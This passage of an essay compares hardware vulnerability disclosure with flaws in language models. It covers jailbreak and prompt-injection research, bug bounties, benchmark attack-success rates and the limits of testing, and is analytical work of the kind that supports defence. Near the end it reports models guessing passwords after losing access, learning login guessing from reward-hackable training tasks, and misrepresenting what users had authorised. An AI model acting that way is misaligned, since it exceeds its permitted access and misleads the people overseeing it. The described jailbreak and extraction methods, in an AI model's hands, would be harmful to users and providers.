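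Owners can also protect themselves without a patch by choosing a longer passcode, restarting a phone that has been out of their sight, or buying a different model. They need to know which phones have the flaw and what an attacker needs to exploit it, but they don't need working code. Apple could have announced this much while the researchers held back the details.

A partial announcement gives attackers a hint. The AMD engineer's short explanation helped outsiders work out Meltdown, and Apple's patch led axi0mX to the boot ROM. But an embargo that lasts until the last affected phone is out of use would keep owners from learning about the flaw for many years. A better limit is the time someone needs to prepare a defence. Once nobody is using the delay to prepare one, the manufacturer should at least tell owners about the risk. Withholding the exploit code for longer can still be justified,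 because most owners have no use for it.

### How researchers disclosed two model flaws

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used open-weight models to search automatically for strings of apparently meaningless tokens that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, make a model comply. Some of these strings also worked on hosted models that the researchers could not inspect, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Anthropic's Claude.

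The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, then published the method and the code. They argued that the technique was simple, resembled earlier work and could be developed by any determined team. Wired's *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots* (2023) reported that the companies had blocked the published examples but did not know how to stop such attacks in general. Blocking the examples fixed only those strings, and anyone with the code could search for new ones. Delaying publication until the companies could fix the whole class of attacks would have meant waiting indefinitely.

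Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used the 90-day embargo that is usual for software for the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They had asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while, it sometimes produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November. The embargo made sense because OpenAI could block the request for all its users. However, they warned that blocking the request would not remove the memorised text from the model.

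### Reports and bounties

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues for making such reports routine for general-purpose AI. It proposes a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, so that developers can reproduce and rank flaws more easily. It also recommends that developers accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test models in good faith. A shared system would pass each report on to everyone whose product may be affected.

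The last proposal addresses the problem that Zou and colleagues faced, which is that an attack on one model may work on several others. Manion's experience suggests that the proposal would be hard to carry out. He doubted that one global coordinator could handle nearly every case with many parties, and CERT/CC instead belongs to a loose network of coordinators. A similar network might work for AI if coordinators can pass a report to one another before the attack spreads.

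Developers already pay for some jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past its classifiers. That July, OpenAI offered the same amount to the first person to get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers with a single jailbreak. Applicants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. OpenAI's general bug bounty had excluded jailbreaks when it opened in 2023.

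These bounties give skilled people a reason to report an attack instead of posting it, and secrecy is worthwhile when it keeps instructions for weapons from spreading. But the agreement also restricts what a finder can say about the developer's response. Project Zero can put pressure on a company because it can publish after its deadline even if the company has done nothing. A researcher who has promised to keep everything secret can't apply that pressure, so a company that pays for silence should at least publish how many jailbreaks it received and whether its defences now stop them.

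### What an embargo could achieve for a model

Suppose a researcher finds a paragraph that makes several companies' models explain how to produce a poison. The provider of a hosted model could do useful work within days:

- add the paragraph and variations on it to the training data for its filters
- search its records for earlier uses and investigate those accounts
- restrict the most dangerous subjects to approved users until the filters improve

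The second measure is much harder for chipmakers, because they don't see what runs on their customers' processors. A provider can also change its filters without publishing the change. Attackers may notice that a known jailbreak has stopped working, but they have no new code to study, whereas axi0mX could study Apple's patch. An embargo on one jailbreak can therefore be short, perhaps as long as it takes to train and test a new filter.

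Deciding whom to tell is difficult. The researcher could contact the large developers, as Zou and colleagues did, but the same paragraph may work on open-weight models that thousands of companies have built into their products. Those companies could add filters if they knew about it, but nobody has a complete list of the companies, and telling them all would be close to telling the public.

The text of a jailbreak is also easy to leak. Someone who learned only that Intel's Gather instruction was unsafe would still have had to build the attack, which took Moghimi two weeks. But anyone who sees a working jailbreak can paste it into a conversation at once, and a skilled person may be able to reconstruct it from a one-sentence description. The researcher can still warn that a certain model has a universal jailbreak without describing the method, which would let a company keep the model out of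 sensitive work in the meantime.

Prompt injection is different because its general cause is already public, and an attacker often has to put the injected text where others can find it. Anyone who examines a web page's code can see an instruction hidden there. An embargo is useful when the flaw is a mistake in a particular application, such as an email agent that sends private files to strangers without asking. The developer can remove that ability with an ordinary fix, often within 90 days, and nobody else needs to know about the mistake until then.

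## Where trained weights differ from silicon

A processor's circuits can't be changed after manufacture, but a model's weights are numbers in a file that its owner can overwrite. A flaw in a model should therefore be much easier to correct than a flaw in a chip, though how much easier depends on who has the file and whether anyone knows which new values would fix the flaw.

### Who can rewrite the weights

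A provider can replace a hosted model's weights for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot change the copies people already have, but whoever holds a copy can.

In February 2026, the Canadian start-up Taalas announced the HC1, a chip whose model weights nobody can rewrite. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains that the weights are in mask ROM, a type of memory whose contents are fixed during manufacture, like those of Apple's boot ROM.

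The HC1 is designed for speed. Unlike an ordinary AI processor, it doesn't have to keep fetching weights from memory as it produces text. Bajic, one of Taalas's founders, claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the rate of the fastest alternative. These are the company's own measurements, but AMD thought the technology promising enough to buy the company. AMD (2026) announced the agreement in August, and *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reported in November that AMD had completed the purchase for up to $2.9 billion.

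The HC1 also has some rewritable memory, so its operator can still adjust how much text the model takes in at once and can add "low-rank adapters". An adapter is a small correction to a large table of weights. Suppose a table W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows:

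W′ = W + BA

B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W, but their product has an entry for every weight in W. The chip can keep W in its wiring and hold only B and A in rewritable memory.

This makes the HC1 writable in a limited way, like a processor with microcode. The adapter can change far more of the model's behaviour than a microcode patch can change of a processor's, because it slightly adjusts every weight in the table. But it cannot adjust each weight independently, because 131,072 numbers determine all 16.8 million corrections. It also cannot change the model's design, for example by adding separate channels for instructions and data.

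Taalas makes chips for specific models, so a different model needs a different chip. The company has to change only two of the chip's metal layers and says it can go from a new model to working hardware in two months. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* points out that this helps only with chips that haven't left the factory.

| Form of release | Who can change the weights | What a correction requires |
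|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, for all users | New weights on the provider's servers |
| Downloaded copies | Whoever has each copy | A new version, which each person has to install |
| Weights fixed in a chip | Nobody, though the operator can add an adapter | A new chip |

A company that runs the HC1 in a data centre can switch it off and move the work to ordinary processors. That would be harder with a chip built into a factory machine. But an analyst quoted by Network World lists industrial cameras and "edge AI", which runs on devices outside data centres, among the most suitable uses for chips like the HC1.

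Fixed weights are more secure in that an intruder can't alter them. But someone who controls the machine could presumably load an adapter that makes the model refuse less. Taalas also stored the weights less precisely than usual, which Bajic admits made the model's answers somewhat worse. Anyone who relies on safety tests of the original Llama would therefore have to repeat them on the chip.

### Why rewriting is not the same as repair

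A developer can change a model's behaviour by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour, which adjusts many weights slightly, or by identifying the weights that most affect a behaviour and editing them directly. Both methods can make a flaw less common, but neither shows that it is gone. Intel's engineers could fix the Pentium's division flaw by correcting specific entries in a table, and could check each new entry against the rules of division. There is no known list of wrong weights to correct for prompt injection. The tendency to follow instructions in outside text is spread over many weights, which also help the model follow its user's instructions.

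Models also lack a full specification. A processor's manual states what each instruction should return, so an engineer can tell whether a result is wrong. Anthropic writes down the values it wants its models to follow, but nobody can calculate from that document whether an answer complies.

Without a specification, it is hard to tell whether a new version of a model is a repair. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injection better than Fable 5 but gave safe responses less often in long conversations about biological weapons. The share of safe responses fell from 94 to 73 per cent through Anthropic's API, but only from 92 to 89 per cent on Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt may have offset much of the change in the weights.

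Hardware fixes have side effects too. Intel's first microcode updates for Spectre made computers restart, but a restart is plainly a fault, and Intel found the cause on two families of chips within weeks. A drop in a model's safe responses could have many causes, since a new version usually includes many changes besides a single correction.

The contrast with hardware is weaker for Spectre variant 1, because the processor does everything its manual requires and still leaks data. Developers can also define some of a model's failures exactly. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, a program checks whether a hidden instruction took effect, so nobody has to judge the wording of an answer. Developers can count how often a model fails in those tests, but they must estimate how often it will fail elsewhere.

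### What 10,000 successful tests can prove

Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the work it will do, and the agent passes them all. If its real failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^10,000. The company wants to know how high p could be before such a good result became unlikely, so it sets that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

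The solution is p ≈ 0.0003, or about 3 in 10,000. If the rate were any higher, the company would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. It can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. But at that rate, the agent would fail about 300 times if customers used it a million times.

Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent. If the company tests 10,000 slightly different versions of one email, it learns little about other emails.

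Random tests of a chip have the same limitation. A tester dividing random numbers on a flawed Pentium would have needed about 27 billion divisions for a 95 per cent chance of finding the error. Intel could also have inspected every entry in the division table, but nobody can inspect every text a model might receive. David C warns that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack.

One of the most encouraging results on prompt injection appeared in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reported that no attack had succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The attacker had ten attempts at each, or 1,290 in total. Even if those attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.23 per cent. They probably weren't, because a model that resists one attack in a scenario is more likely to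 resist the next. If each scenario counts as a single test, the limit rises to 2.3 per cent.

Real attackers also choose their inputs, so an average success rate can understate the danger. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 tasks in which it operated a computer through its screen, with 200 attacks on each task. With extended thinking, where the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, 0.54 per cent of the attacks succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of these were on the same task, so an attacker who targeted only that task would have succeeded about 7.5 per cent of the time.

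An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 63 per cent of the time within 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that almost all attacks failed in some situations, while in others they soon succeeded. Part of the reason, according to Schneier and Raghavan's essay on Schneier on Security, is that training concentrates on average cases, while security depends on extreme ones.

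### Which models inherit the flaw

Researchers can usually say whether a new chip has an old flaw. Apple's A14 does not have the fault behind usbliter8, and Intel's Cascade Lake has Spectre but not Meltdown. Prompt injection still works at least occasionally on each new model tested, so it is more useful to compare how often it succeeds.

Anthropic publishes such rates in its system cards. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in its 2026 test of 129 browser scenarios, with extended thinking on and the extra safeguards off. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, and the others come from Anthropic. The two sources appear to describe the same test, since they give the same result for Opus 4.8.

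| Model line | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4.6: 50.7% | Sonnet 5: 0.93% |
| Opus | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.70% |
| Mythos | Mythos Preview: 5.9% | Mythos 5: 29.7% |

Two of the three successors were much more resistant than their predecessors, but Mythos 5 was five times as vulnerable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 appear to have reversed that decline in resistance, since *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* gives a rate of 2.64 per cent for the browser test in their system card.

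Progress was also uneven in 2025, when Anthropic used a different attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time against both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but 8.0 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5. Because the attacks were different, these rates are not comparable with those in the table and do not show that Anthropic's models became worse between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8.

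Outside tests allow comparisons between companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition, held by Gray Swan, in which people tried to plant instructions in material that AI agents read. Gray Swan then built a benchmark with government institutes in Britain and the United States and several AI developers, including Anthropic. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, from a new set of 28 scenarios. It measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

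| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These figures come from Anthropic's system card, so they are less independent than the benchmark. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

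GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more resistant than GPT-5.5, so a newer model does not necessarily do better. The ranking also depends on the test. Sonnet 5 had the best result in Anthropic's browser test but the worst of the four Claude models here. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attacks in outside content had average success rates of 3.77 per cent against Sol, 3.32 against Terra and 2.94 against Luna. Luna was therefore the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models in those tests, although it was by far the least resistant in Gray Swan's. A company choosing between them would need to know which test was more like its own use.

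### Whether training is solving the problem

Many recent results support an optimistic view. Within a few months, Anthropic cut the success rate of browser attacks on its Opus models by almost 90%, without changing the basic way the model reads text. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes prompt injection as approaching solved, but cautions that this could change at any time. If success rates keep falling, the lack of a complete fix will matter less for ordinary work.

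The main objection is that a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist over time. Anthropic warns that such tests can create a false sense of security, citing the study in which adaptive attacks broke most of 12 published defences. It stopped using an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded in a coding test. By July, Anthropic was reporting a success rate of about 7 per cent against the later Opus 4.8 in a coding test where the attacker learned from its earlier attempts. The higher rate may reflect better attacks rather than a weaker model.

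Opus 5 also did well against attackers of this kind. Anthropic tested models on coding and on operating a computer using Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that repeatedly refines its attacks. With extended thinking on, Opus 5 reduced the attacks' success rate in both tests from about 7 per cent to less than 0.6 per cent. The computer test is the better evidence because Shade refined its attacks directly on the test's tasks, whereas for the coding test it refined them on earlier models before attacking the new one. Neither test replaces skilled people attacking the finished product, and Anthropic was still setting up a bounty programme for that when it published the results.

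The tests can also overstate the danger. Shade had 200 attempts at each task and could practise on it, while a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and risks being noticed after repeated failures. But one hidden instruction on a popular web page may reach thousands of agents. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker who reaches 1,000 agents has about a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent.

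*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, but still calls prevention impossible in general, which nobody has proved. The recent gains are large, but they show only that the flaw has become less frequent in the situations tested. Nobody has identified a change that removed its cause.

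Improvements to the weights also help only when the improved model handles the request. Fable 5.1's filters sometimes pass a request to an older model. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the coding test was against one of these fallback models, usually Opus 4.8, as were 21 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test. A filter meant to prevent one kind of harm can therefore expose the user to another. Anthropic could reduce this risk by choosing a more resistant fallback model, such as Opus 5, or by letting users stop the task instead.

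### Models change faster than chips

Developers can replace a model's weights within months, but a flawed chip can remain in use for many years. Apple began selling the iPhone XS, which has the boot ROM flaw behind usbliter8, in 2018 and was still issuing software fixes for the phone in October 2026. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in February, May and July of 2026. A company that used the newest Opus model throughout this period could have switched to new weights twice in less time than Intel usually needs to design a processor.

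Chips like the HC1 could slow this down. The Next Platform argues that customers may accept them because the time between major model releases is getting longer and people become attached to particular models. Anthropic's release dates do not support the first claim, but the protests over GPT-4o give some support to the second. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that Llama 3.1 dates from mid-2024, which made it old by AI standards when Taalas announced its chip. An analyst told Network World that buyers should treat the model and chip as a single asset with a short life, since they become obsolete together. A buyer who has paid for thousands of such chips will have a financial reason to keep a flawed model running.

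Fast replacement has a drawback for hosted models too. Engineers have studied Spectre on some of the same processors since 2018, so they know a great deal about how those processors fail. By the time researchers understand one model's weak points, its provider may have replaced it. The researchers then have to test the new model from the beginning, and the result may be worse, as it was for Mythos 5. Attackers also lose some of their knowledge, but perhaps less. Gray Swan could build its benchmark from attacks that worked on several models, and an attacker can likewise collect attacks likely to still work on the next release.

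Some people and companies will keep using old models after better ones are available, so the pace of new releases gives only a best case for how quickly a flaw disappears from use.

### Harm without an attacker

Spectre and checkm8 do no harm until somebody exploits them. Some hardware faults, such as the Pentium's division bug, need no attacker, but they affect only a particular operation. A model that controls tools, however, can take a harmful action that nobody asked for, then follow it with others. During internal use at Anthropic in 2026, an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service.

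Training can produce such behaviour by mistake. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that some of the practice tasks Anthropic used to teach Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer rewarded it for guessing login details, and the model began to guess them in other situations. Anthropic checked its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded some form of hacking or made it possible. Earlier models had not been able to find these openings, and Anthropic had not checked again with newer ones. It removed the affected tasks from future training until it could improve them.

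A chipmaker can also build a mistake into every copy of a product, but making a processor faster doesn't normally give it new behavior, such as searching for passwords. When a model's general ability improves, a training mistake that was harmless before can become harmful. A developer therefore has to repeat its checks as models improve, even if the training tasks stay the same.

Rare behaviour of this kind is hard to find by testing. According to the same commentary, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented what its user had authorised, or otherwise worked around restrictions, less than 0.01 per cent of the time. A rate just below that would mean almost 100 cases in a million. At that rate, a run of 10,000 random tests would find about one case on average, and more than a third of such runs would find none.

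Limiting outsiders' access protects iPhone owners from checkm8, but it does not prevent this kind of harm by an agent. An agent that reads only its owner's notes can still guess a password when it loses access to a service. The service can limit the damage by locking the account after a few wrong guesses, which works whether they come from a thief, a hijacked agent or an agent that is only trying to finish its task.
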